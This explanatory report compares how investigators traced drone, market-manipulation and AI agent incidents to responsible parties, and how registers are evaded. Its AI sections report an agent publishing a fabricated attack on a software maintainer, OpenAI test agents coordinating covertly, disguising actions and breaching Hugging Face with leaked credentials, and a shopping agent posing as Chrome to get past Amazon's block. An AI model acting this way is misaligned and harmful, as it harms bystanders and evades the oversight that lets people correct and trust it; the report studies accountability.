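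Sussex Police collected 129 reports of drone activity and judged that 109 came from credible witnesses, including airport staff, police officers and a pilot. But they recovered no drone they could connect to the disruption, and no verified photograph or video has emerged. Skeptics have questioned whether there was a drone at all, but the police maintain that there was, and think there may have been at least two. They ruled out 96 people of interest and closed the inquiry in September 2019, after nine months, without identifying anyone responsible.

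Britain didn't make drone registration compulsory until November 30, 2019. An earlier start probably wouldn't have solved this case, because witnesses can't read a registration number on a small object in the dark, and Britain had no Remote ID requirement at the time. In the four-link model, p2 was zero, so even a complete and accurate register wouldn't have produced a name.

A register could even have made the investigation worse. Two days after the first sighting, police arrested an innocent couple who lived near the airport, one of whom flew model aircraft as a hobby. Newspapers published their names and pictures before the police released them without charge, and in 2020 the force agreed to pay them about £200,000 in compensation and legal costs. If the police had had a list of, say, 400 registered drone owners within a few miles of Gatwick, at most a few of them could have been responsible.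 But officers under pressure to make an arrest might have treated being on the list as grounds for suspicion.

### The cases compared

| Incident | Trace left behind | Evidence that identified someone | Time taken | Part played by registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash: the large seller | Completed E-mini trades | Trading records for individual accounts | 5 days until the CFTC's chairman described the trader to Congress | Futures register in force; probably helped |
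| Flash crash: Sarao | Canceled E-mini orders | A whistleblower's analysis; CME already knew his name | Almost 5 years until arrest | Futures register in force; didn't prompt the case |
| Knight Capital | Orders under the firm's member code | The code and the firm's own statement | Same day for the firm; no individual charged | Large traders had to file; not needed |
| Staten Island | A motor and part of an arm | Serial number and DJI's sales records | Within 2 weeks | Hobbyist rule not in force; none reported |
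| Los Angeles | A piece of the drone in the wing | The piece, by a method officials didn't disclose | 22 days until charges | In force, but may not have covered the drone; role undisclosed |
| Gatwick | Eyewitness reports | None | Closed after 9 months | Not yet compulsory |

The times aren't strictly comparable. Investigators usually know a suspect's name before they announce it, so the 22 days in Los Angeles and the five years in Sarao's case are upper limits on how long identification took.

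Investigators had a piece of the drone in both drone cases they solved. In Staten Island, and possibly in Los Angeles, they then used a private company's ordinary business records in place of a register. Those records also have gaps. If the Staten Island pilot had bought the drone secondhand for cash, DJI would have named the previous owner, who might not have remembered the buyer.

### Why the famous cases may mislead

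Registration did not clearly make the difference in any of these five incidents, but this is weak evidence against it because some kind of register was in force in only three of them. Even if registration were decisive in 30% of incidents, there would be about a one in three chance (0.7³, or 0.34) that it was decisive in none of three incidents picked at random.

These incidents are also not a random sample. They are famous because they caused great alarm, and that alarm brought in the FBI, federal accident investigators or a large police inquiry, so a register had less to add than it would in an ordinary case. Routine uses of a register, such as an officer looking up the owner of a drone that landed in someone's garden, don't make the news.

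Ordinary drone cases depend on a live signal that reveals the pilot's position, because an officer who meets the pilot in person can ask for a name. After the Los Angeles collision, the FBI and local agencies formed a team that detected drones as soon as someone switched them on, located the controller and sent officers there. The U.S. Forest Service's *Busy airspace* reports 49 detections and intercepts in one day. WSB-TV reports that federal agents also tracked drones back to their pilots during the 2026 World Cup in Atlanta, and that most of the operators didn't appear to have criminal intentions. It is unclear from public accounts how much of this detection relied on Remote ID and how much on other radio signals.

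Away from big events, the FAA has relied heavily on information from local police. Its safety inspectors said reports from state and local police were generally their most useful source, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019). But 9 of the 11 law enforcement agencies GAO asked said officers might not know how to respond to a drone incident or what information to pass on. Many minor incidents from that period may have gone unsolved because nobody wrote down a serial number or a witness's name.

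A fair test of a register would compare similar incidents with and without one. The court's decision in *Taylor v. Huerta* meant that for several months only commercial operators had to register. Researchers could have checked whether the FAA identified fewer of the hobbyists behind reported incidents in those months than before or after, with commercial operators as the comparison. The result would have been less clear because many hobbyists who had registered earlier stayed in the database. The data were also poor. In 2019 GAO found that the FAA hadn't fully analyzed its records for trends in drone incidents and couldn't easily pick out the drone entries among them.

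## How AI agent incidents were traced

Investigators in the market and drone cases worked from trading records, wreckage and witnesses. An AI agent leaves accounts and server logs, which are often split between several companies. Two incidents from 2026 left enough public evidence to show how people searched for whoever was behind them.

### The agent called MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python tool for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to it on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought AI had clearly written the proposal. The account's profile was full of crab and lobster emoji, a hint that it ran on OpenClaw, free software for operating AI agents. Shambaugh rejected the code. The agent, which called itself MJ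 Rathbun, then researched him and published a 1,100-word blog post accusing him of prejudice.

Shambaugh could see the account, its public activity and its blog, but not who ran it. He later told an interviewer that he was lucky the agent had identified itself as an agent (Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). If it had posed as a person, he might have spent his time looking for an angry programmer and worrying about what that programmer would do next.

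#### 59 hours without a break

Shambaugh asked the public for help, and a reader named Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a post on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, reports that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The account published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch.

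No human keeps up a steady pace for 59 hours, so software was almost certainly doing the routine work. But the timing couldn't show whether someone had asked for the attack. The operator could have ordered it before the session began or in a message partway through.

The timing of the agent's activity didn't help locate the operator either. Investigators sometimes guess a hacker's time zone from the hours they keep, but this agent was active around the clock. Shambaugh plotted its activity by time of day and concluded that the pattern mostly reflected when American users were online, because the agent spent much of its time replying to other people. Its own statements were no more useful. In one comment it described instructions from its operator but also claimed to have deployed itself.

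#### An operator without a name

Shambaugh invited the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, but asked for proof that they controlled the agent. The operator was to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. Like a digital signature, this would prove control without revealing a name.

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In an account published on The Shamblog, they described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They said they had run it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and sent it only very short messages. They also said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it appeared.

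The operator posted on the agent's blog, so they evidently controlled it. Most of the rest of the account depends on their word. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent had acted without instructions at 75%, the chance that the operator had directed the attack at 20%, and the chance that a human had written everything at 5%. The attack contained obvious fabrications and appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written it. Its style also differed from the operator's; for example, the agent's posts used straight apostrophes and the operator's used curly ones. However, no outsider had logs of the operator's messages to the agent, and an operator who had ordered the attack would have a strong reason to deny it. Shambaugh was careful and well informed, but he was also the target, so his percentages are best read as one person's judgment.

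The operator had switched between AI models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. This would have made it harder for a provider to notice a problem. It would have done less to hide the operator's identity, because an investigator would need payment details from only one provider, and any provider that billed the operator might have them. If the provider whose model wrote the attack had kept its logs, it could have searched them for the published text. But an investigator would first have had to work out which providers to ask.

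Nobody appears to have published the operator's name since. Shambaugh found clues to where the operator lived and what sort of person they were, but kept these to himself because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* page lists the agent itself as the deployer, so that public record doesn't identify a responsible person.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, the AI hosting company Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours from more than 17,000 recorded events. It still didn't know which AI model the agents ran on or who operated them, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

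Some of the evidence pointed to the wrong people. The agents had logged in with Hugging Face users' login details, which had leaked onto the internet. They had also stored files in an account at another company, which OpenAI's later report calls "Organization 1". That account belonged to a bystander whose login details had also leaked. If Hugging Face had looked up the owners of these accounts, it could have identified every owner correctly and still found only innocent people.

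#### How two investigations met

OpenAI's technical report describes how the company found out that the agents were its own:

1. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
2. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff linked this to ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws, and began shutting the test down. They saw no connection with Hugging Face.
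3. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from the Organization 1 account and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach.
4. The same day, Hugging Face told OpenAI that the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account had both turned up in its investigation.

The matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence, since anyone could have obtained leaked login details. The server name pointed to OpenAI, and the shared account made a coincidence much less likely. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

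Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from the weekend of the attack to that announcement, although by OpenAI's account it told Hugging Face a day earlier. Most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI was looking, since the alert came eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems on July 11. OpenAI then took at most a day and a half to make the connection.

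The alert also came partly by luck, because it was triggered by later activity inside OpenAI's own network that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped when the attack ended on July 13, OpenAI might have had no reason to search. Hugging Face had the server name, but it is unclear when it found the name or whether it recognized it as OpenAI's. Hugging Face may already have had this lead to the attacker on July 17, when OpenAI asked whether its data was safe.

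#### Which agents

Hugging Face needed to know which company was responsible. OpenAI also needed to know what its individual agents had done, so it invited three outside researchers to investigate. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

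The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. To test how complete the set was, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The researchers could therefore trace messages to particular agents, but it took six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 worth of AI usage. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

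The agents' names did not reliably show which agent had sent a message. Each agent chose its own name, two of the most important had nearly identical names, and any agent could post under any name. On July 13, one admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. A signature showed that a message came from whichever agent had first claimed the name, but no outside authority vouched for that claim. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. The researchers never located the agent that introduced the signing scheme.

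OpenAI had made tracing harder by giving many of its agents the same credential for the shared service. The service's log could show that a research agent had acted, but not which one. Agents had also disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although all the examples the researchers found were small tests.

Even with complete logs, responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face would have been hard to assign because many agents contributed to it, which is known as the problem of many hands. One agent prompted the search for Hugging Face login details, another found some and posted them, and a third was the first to run commands on the company's servers. Others assigned work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinator, but that coordinator wasn't one of the attack's main organizers.

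#### Which person

No public account appears to name a person responsible. OpenAI's report identifies "on-call response staff" and leaders in charge of incident response only by role. Under their agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behavior but not the company's safeguards or response.

The roles that matter are still fairly clear. Someone designed the test, and someone approved restarting it on July 7, after agents had caused an outage. Someone also decided how to respond to an alert from OpenAI's monitoring on June 27, two weeks before the breach. Responders correctly traced the activity behind that alert to an ExploitGym test whose agents were passing messages to one another, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to be stopped.

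On June 27, the company running the test traced the activity to a system, but this didn't lead anyone to stop the agents. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. OpenAI now plans to spell out who may pause or end a test when agents misbehave, which suggests that this had been unclear. Staff who receive the most severe alerts can end an experiment themselves.

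Publishing the name of whoever was on call on June 27 could easily make that employee take the blame for a test that others designed and approved. But if the company keeps every name private, outsiders can't tell how far up the warning went.

Under the main US hacking law, prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, and a former Justice Department official told Johnson he wouldn't look to that law as it stands. But Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, replied that a company can't keep pleading ignorance after the second or third such incident. Either way, a prosecutor would probably want to know who had seen the June alert and what they understood from it.

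Officials have so far pursued the company, OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it to find out whether its safety controls broke consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports a Senate investigation. *Oversight Letter to OpenAI* (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) asked the company to publish its logs and say when and how it first learned of the incident. Casar later called OpenAI's response insufficient because the company hadn't released the logs (Rep. Casar's office).

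Without those logs, outsiders cannot repeat the tracing. OpenAI voluntarily gave Wijk and colleagues access and kept the right to remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. In September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) warned that changes OpenAI was making could make this kind of investigation harder.

### Cases the provider traced

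OpenAI's investigation also worked in the opposite direction, from the agents to the people they had affected. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its models had broken into four accounts on four services, and said it would notify the services' owners. Owners notified this way learn who was responsible without having to ask. But this method can only identify victims through the provider's records. When reporters asked on July 29 whether the agents might have hacked more systems, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "There could be, yeah" (Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, 2026).

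By October, Johnson described such incidents as seemingly routine and listed Anthropic, Meta and Google alongside OpenAI as companies whose models had carried them out. One report he cites, from late September, covers OpenAI's statement that AI models had accessed Australian government systems, so that news also came from the AI company.

The clearest example of provider logs leading to an outside attacker is slightly older. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding tool against about 30 organizations. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but didn't name any individuals. Because the hackers used Anthropic's hosted service, one company had both their accounts and a record of their requests. Hugging Face had no such records for OpenAI's agents, and MJ Rathbun's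 operator had split their activity among several companies.

These cases probably make provider logs look more effective than they are, because the public hears about an incident when a provider detects it and chooses to disclose it. When an operator runs an open model on a private computer, there is no provider to detect or disclose the incident.

### What would have shortened the search

Any new measure has to do better than the actual searches did. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward after six days but never gave a name. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face nine days after the first breach and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Nobody has tested the measures below on real incidents, so the table gives judgments based on these two cases.

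| Measure | MJ Rathbun | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Register of agent providers | Only if it checked identities | Probably no help |
| Signed agent IDs | Proof of control; a name only through a provider or an identity check | No help to Hugging Face; some help inside OpenAI |
| Named sponsor | A name, if GitHub verified it | Possibly three or four days sooner |
| Comparing technical traces early | Little help | Up to four days sooner |

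#### A provider register

The person who ran the agent MJ Rathbun would have counted as its provider under the draft AI AGENT Act. The agent worked through GitHub's official tools, so if GitHub was large enough to fall under the Act, it could have refused an unregistered agent. But the draft doesn't require proof of identity, so the operator could have registered under an invented name, and Shambaugh would have learned only that name.

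Hugging Face could easily have contacted OpenAI, one of the best-known AI companies in the world, but it had no reason to. A register of providers wouldn't have given it one. The server name could have, and a directory of server names might have helped if Hugging Face hadn't recognized the name.

#### Signed agent IDs

A signature could have shown that the same agent wrote the code and the blog post, but the agent had already linked the two. A signature would also have given the operator a cleaner way to prove control than Shambaugh's unique code. To learn the operator's name, Shambaugh would have needed an ID issued by a company that knew its customer, such as one of the model providers. But OpenClaw ran on the operator's own machine, so the operator could have removed such an ID before anything reached GitHub.

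The Hugging Face attackers logged in with other people's details, so they were unlikely to attach an honest ID. OpenAI could have made its network equipment add one to every outgoing request. But some of the attack passed through other companies' services, and those requests could have arrived without the ID.

A separate credential for each agent inside OpenAI would have made the later reconstruction easier, but it wouldn't have revealed the attack sooner, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to tell the agents apart on July 11.

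#### A named sponsor

GitHub's terms already make the human who sets up an automated account responsible for it and require a valid email address. In that sense MJ Rathbun had a sponsor, but Shambaugh could not identify that person. If GitHub had verified the person's name, a court could have ordered GitHub to disclose it, though this would probably have taken weeks or months.

Finding the operator might not have stopped the agent sooner. The operator already knew about the complaints because the agent had reported them, but told it to "act more professional" and left it running. An operator whose real name was on file might have switched it off that day. That possible effect on the operator's behavior is a better argument for a sponsor here than being able to find the operator.

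Hugging Face couldn't have searched a list of sponsors inside OpenAI, but a sponsor might have recognized the attack from Hugging Face's announcement, which described agents that appeared to run on software built for security research. Anyone responsible for ExploitGym who knew about the June alert and the July outage would have had good reason to check their own logs on July 16. OpenAI noticed the announcement by the next day but seems to have read it only as a customer. A sponsor who made the link could have saved three or four days, assuming that OpenAI had told them about both earlier problems and that they read other companies' security notices. Listing a sponsor in a directory wouldn't ensure either.

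#### Comparing notes

The two companies solved the case by comparing what they had found. Assuming Hugging Face had found the server name by July 16, it could have sent the name to security teams at the main AI developers, and OpenAI could have recognized its own server that day. This would have required only a list of contacts and a willingness to share, not a register. Sharing has risks, however. A real attacker might learn what the victim knows, and sharing the Organization 1 account could have cast suspicion on its innocent owner.

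Better monitoring at OpenAI could have saved more time than any of these. The company has since installed a system that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, and estimates that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight and about its own system, but if it is roughly right, staff could have identified the agents and shut them down before Hugging Face had a breach to investigate.

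## How registration has been evaded

An operator may be missing from a register because it chose to hide, didn't know it had to register, or is exempt. An investigator finds no record in any of these cases, but the remedies differ. Publicity can reach a hobbyist who has never heard of registration but won't persuade a smuggler to register, and someone who flies a drone under the 250-gram limit for fun isn't evading the rules, because they don't have to register. Registered operators can also avoid being traced by sending no identifier, sending a false one, or registering under someone else's name.

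### Traders who didn't file

The SEC brought its first case under the large trader rule almost twelve years after adopting it. In July 2023 the broker Cantor Fitzgerald agreed to settle without admitting or denying the findings, according to White & Case's *Large Traders and Broker-Dealers Reminded of Rule 13h-1 Obligations*. Cantor had filed its first Form 13H in 2011 but filed no annual update for ten years, according to Perkins Coie's *SEC Brings Rarely Seen Rule 13h-1/Form 13H Enforcement Action*. It paid a $1.4 million penalty.

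Cantor was both a large trader and a broker for other large traders, and the SEC found failures in both roles. As a broker, it hadn't identified customers who it had reason to know were over the threshold. The SEC relies on brokers to catch traders who don't come forward, so the backup failed too. Investigators could still have asked Cantor for its customers' names through blue sheets. The failure would mainly have slowed them down, especially after a market-wide fall, when they would have had to work out which of many accounts belonged to large firms.

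The SEC called Cantor's violations willful, but in securities law that means only that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule. Carelessness seems more likely than concealment, because the SEC already supervised Cantor as a broker and had its details from 2011, so the firm had little to gain by hiding.

SEC examiners had warned the industry about the same problems in a 2020 risk alert, but Cantor's violations continued until May 2023. Such alerts describe what examiners have seen but don't measure how common it is, so the 2020 alert doesn't show how many other firms had stopped filing.

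In September 2024 the SEC settled with 11 firms, mainly over missing reports of their shareholdings. AltsWire's *SEC Orders Firms to Pay $3.4 Million in Penalties* reports that two of them had also failed to file Form 13H: NEPC, a US investment consultant, and Nationale-Nederlanden, a Polish pension fund manager. NEPC paid no penalty for the missing forms because it reported its own failure and cooperated. That leniency makes sense if the aim is attribution, because it encourages firms to report their own mistakes, and even a late form identifies the trader.

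The law firm Fried Frank counted only a handful of earlier cases over unfiled shareholding reports in 25 years, and even fewer under the large trader rule. Enforcement is so rare that the number of cases is almost useless for estimating how many traders have failed to register, and there appears to be no published estimate.

The SEC could probably make a list of large traders that have failed to register. The Consolidated Audit Trail gives each customer the same code at every broker and also records large trader identification numbers (LTIDs). Staff could add up each customer's trades and list the customers above the threshold with no LTID. This would also catch a fund that stays below the threshold at each of several brokers but exceeds it in total. It would miss parent companies that cross the threshold only when several subsidiaries' trades are combined, because each subsidiary has its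 own code.

### Drone owners who didn't register

Under US law, someone who knowingly flies an unregistered drone that should be registered can go to prison for up to three years, or longer if the flight is connected to drug trafficking. Prosecutors have used this law against very different people:

- In 2020 a federal court in Georgia sentenced a man to four years for an attempt to fly marijuana into a state prison. One of the charges he admitted was operating an unregistered drone.
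- In early 2024 prosecutors charged a Pennsylvania man whose drone had interrupted a football playoff game in Baltimore. According to the Justice Department, he said he had relied on the drone's app to warn him of restrictions.
- In December 2024 they charged a California man who had flown over Vandenberg Space Force Base. Investigators said his phone showed that he had searched for the base's drone rules.

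The prison smuggler had an obvious reason to avoid registration. The man at the football game may not have known the airspace rules, although the registration charge required prosecutors to show that he knew the drone was unregistered.

In the Baltimore case, a state trooper followed the drone to where it landed. At Vandenberg, security staff detected the drone and found the pilot in a nearby park. Both men were found despite the missing registration because somebody saw the drone in time and could reach the pilot. The missing registration then gave prosecutors an additional charge.

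The same is true of many civil penalties. In August 2024 the FAA announced $341,413 in fines, proposed or issued, against 27 people for flights that broke its rules. Several of the drones were allegedly unregistered, but their flights had attracted attention for other reasons, such as being near a stadium or a police operation. These figures do not include unregistered pilots who were never found.

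The share of drones that are illegally unregistered is unknown. The FAA's forecasts of the recreational fleet start from registrations, so they can't measure how many owners never registered. One way to estimate the share would be to take the serial numbers that Remote ID sensors pick up, remove models light enough to be exempt, and check the rest against the register. This would miss drones that don't broadcast, which are probably registered less often than those that do.

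The FAA relies mainly on penalties to counter evasion, but it has published no evidence on whether its tougher enforcement since January 2026 has led more owners to register. China is instead adding a technical block. A national standard due to take effect in May 2026 requires that new civilian drones be unable to fly until their owners have registered under their real names. This should work well for owners who forget to register, and less well against people who build their own drones or register under a friend's name. No results seem to be available yet.

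### Silent drones and false broadcasts

A registered owner can still avoid being traced if the drone broadcasts no Remote ID signal, and a false signal can lead police to somebody else. There seems to be no well-documented US case of a pilot falsifying Remote ID to escape identification. Such falsification may be rare, or it may go unnoticed. Most of the faults that testers have documented came from manufacturers, and no one knows what share of drones broadcast correctly.

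In a 2023 paper, Schiller and colleagues in Germany reported flaws in DJI's tracking signal, which predates the FAA's rule. The flaws would have let someone change a drone's serial number or defeat the tracking. DJI fixed them before the paper was published, which protected drones whose owners installed the fix. The research shows that the reliability of a serial number sent by a drone depends on the software sending it.

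Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and as with Remote ID for drones, the messages carry no proof of who sent them. In 2021 the data analyst Bjorn Bergman reported false tracks for about 100 warships, some of which appeared to enter disputed waters when they were elsewhere. Drones may not attract the same kind of deception, since few people gain from inventing a hobbyist's flight, but a smuggler could gain a lot by using false messages to send police to the wrong address.

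Detection that doesn't depend on Remote ID has the best record of any countermeasure. A drone and its controller usually exchange other radio signals, which a trained team can use to find the pilot, as federal agents did at major events. But such teams are expensive and can't be everywhere. Digital signatures for Remote ID would make copied serial numbers easier to spot but wouldn't help with a drone that doesn't broadcast Remote ID.

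### AI agents that look like human shoppers

Companies have already been accused of disguising their AI agents, and the best-documented case is in court. The AI search company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place an order. Amazon wants the assistant to identify itself as an AI agent, and Perplexity has refused.

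A letter from Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, sets out Amazon's account of what happened:

1. In November 2024 Perplexity was placing orders for its users through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed itself. It agreed to stop.
2. By August 2025 Comet was shopping through customers' own accounts, and it presented itself to Amazon as the Google Chrome browser.
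3. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked it.
4. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block.

Amazon's records identified only Perplexity when it shopped through its own accounts, and only the customer when Comet used the customer's account. Neither record would be enough to sort out a dispute like the one over Ana's printer paper, because an investigator would need to know both who gave the instructions and whose software carried them out.

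According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the identifier Amazon wanted would have let Amazon recognize and block Perplexity's assistant. Perplexity therefore had a strong reason to refuse that was unrelated to escaping blame for an incident.

#### The arguments

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, and a similar California law. It argues that it can't protect customers from an agent it can't see. Kaba's letter cites security researchers who tricked Comet into visiting fake websites and giving away data. Amazon also says Comet may miss better prices or delivery options. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Amazon argues that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's own because Perplexity's servers sent it instructions for navigating the store.

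Perplexity replied that its users were the ones visiting Amazon, using Comet as a tool. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to keep people from avoiding the ads in its store. Both companies have money at stake. Amazon earns more when people see its ads and recommendations, and Perplexity's product is worth less if the largest online store can block it.

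#### The rulings

In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. Higher-court stays kept the order from taking effect, according to a legal alert by Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026). On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to rule on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law, applies to AI agents.

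The court's reasoning depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. It held that the assistant can't access them in the legal sense because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity doesn't access them either, the court held, because the users do. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for shopping with an agent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

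Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). That appears to be the latest ruling, and it doesn't decide the whole case. On September 21 Amazon filed a new version of its complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

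The August ruling offers little guidance on attribution in general, but it favors attributing an agent's actions to the user, who is the easiest party to find because Amazon already knows its customers' names and addresses. If courts usually did this, investigators could reach a person quickly but might never look at the company that designed the agent. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does to help its users. He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against the maker of ticket-buying software. In his reading, customers operated the software, while its maker helped by sending their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them.

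#### Refusing service

Amazon has since tried to block another agent, Meta's new assistant, Muse. Over the weekend of September 19 and 20, people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a message that it was unauthorized, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse and had said at launch that the agent can't see people's passwords.

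Websites usually list the automated visitors they don't want in a file called robots.txt, which relies on visitors' cooperation. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Amazon couldn't use this file against Muse because the agent gave no name to list. Amazon must have recognized it some other way, so a large company can evidently detect and refuse at least some agents that don't identify themselves. But Amazon says its 2025 block on Comet lasted only a day, and a small shop would probably find such agents much harder to block.

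In August 2025 the web traffic company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using software that posed as Chrome to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared software. Cloudflare said the disguised software made 3 to 6 million requests a day, and removed Perplexity from its list of verified visitors. Perplexity answered that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Although Cloudflare sees a great deal of web traffic, it couldn't settle the dispute over whose requests these were.

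Perplexity is not alone in this, since Staufer and colleagues found several agents that used a name resembling Chrome's. As long as websites can block any agent that identifies itself, providers will have a reason to disguise their agents. Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would weaken that reason by requiring large platforms to accept registered agents. Providers might still hide their agents to avoid the duties that come with registration, but they would no longer need to do so to get access to those platforms.

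### Traders behind another firm's account

A broker can know which customer placed an order without knowing who decided to place it. In a common arrangement, a trading firm opens a master account at a broker and divides it into sub-accounts for individual traders. This is legal, and a firm may do it just to keep its desks separate. But in 2011, SEC examiners warned brokers that some sub-accounts belonged to traders whose identities the broker didn't know, and that those traders sometimes divided their accounts further.

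The SEC sued over such an arrangement in March 2017. Avalon, a foreign trading firm, gave hundreds of day traders, mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia, access to US markets through the New York broker Lek Securities. The SEC alleged that they made more than $28 million over several years, largely by moving prices with orders they didn't intend to have filled. It also alleged that Sergey Pustelnik, who worked at Lek, secretly helped control Avalon. In November 2019 a jury found Avalon, its owner and Pustelnik liable. Lek and its chief executive had already settled.

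It was easy to trace an Avalon order to the firm but harder to trace it to a person. The broker's customer was the firm, the person who placed the order might be one of hundreds of traders abroad, and one of the people in charge wasn't on record as such. An LTID would have had the same limitation, because Form 13H relies on the firm to report honestly who really runs it.

Broker monitoring was a weak remedy in this case. Lek had controls meant to detect this kind of trading but, according to the SEC, relaxed them after Avalon complained. Lek had a commercial reason to be lenient, and one of its employees had a stronger one. The scheme ended only after regulators became involved, so the case supports supervising brokers more than relying on them.

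### Trusts and shell companies in the aircraft register

The FAA's main aircraft register, which mostly covers crewed aircraft and is separate from its system for small drones, has long included names that don't identify the person behind the aircraft. US law allows only citizens, permanent residents and certain US companies and trusts to register an aircraft, but a foreign owner can legally transfer the title to a US trustee, who then appears in the register. An American who wants privacy can register through a company.

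In March 2020 GAO published a review of fraud and abuse in this register, which then listed about 300,000 aircraft. It found that the FAA generally accepted what applicants said about themselves without verifying it. GAO warned that criminals could use trusts and layers of companies to hide who really owned an aircraft. It made 15 recommendations, including that the FAA collect more details about the people behind companies. GAO didn't estimate how many entries were fraudulent, and its findings can't be used to calculate a fraud rate for drones.

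In 2019 the Texas television station WFAA reported that more than 1,000 aircraft were registered to post office boxes in Onalaska, a small town with no airport. One company, Aircraft Guaranty, was behind the boxes and acted as trustee for the aircraft's foreign owners. Many of those owners may have had ordinary reasons for using a trustee, but some aircraft had turned up in drug investigations. In 2023 a federal jury convicted the company's owner of conspiracy charges that included drug trafficking and money laundering.

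An investigator who looked up one of these aircraft would have found a real company that could answer questions. That is better than a false name, as long as the trustee is honest and knows its customer. If the trustee is part of the scheme, contacting it may warn the people under investigation.

#### Renewal and identity checks

In 2010 the FAA estimated that about a third of its 357,000 aircraft records were inaccurate, often because owners had moved, sold the aircraft or scrapped it without telling the agency. To correct the records, it made every owner register again over the next three years and renew regularly after that. The register had shrunk by more than 50,000 entries by the time of GAO's review, probably mainly because of renewal.

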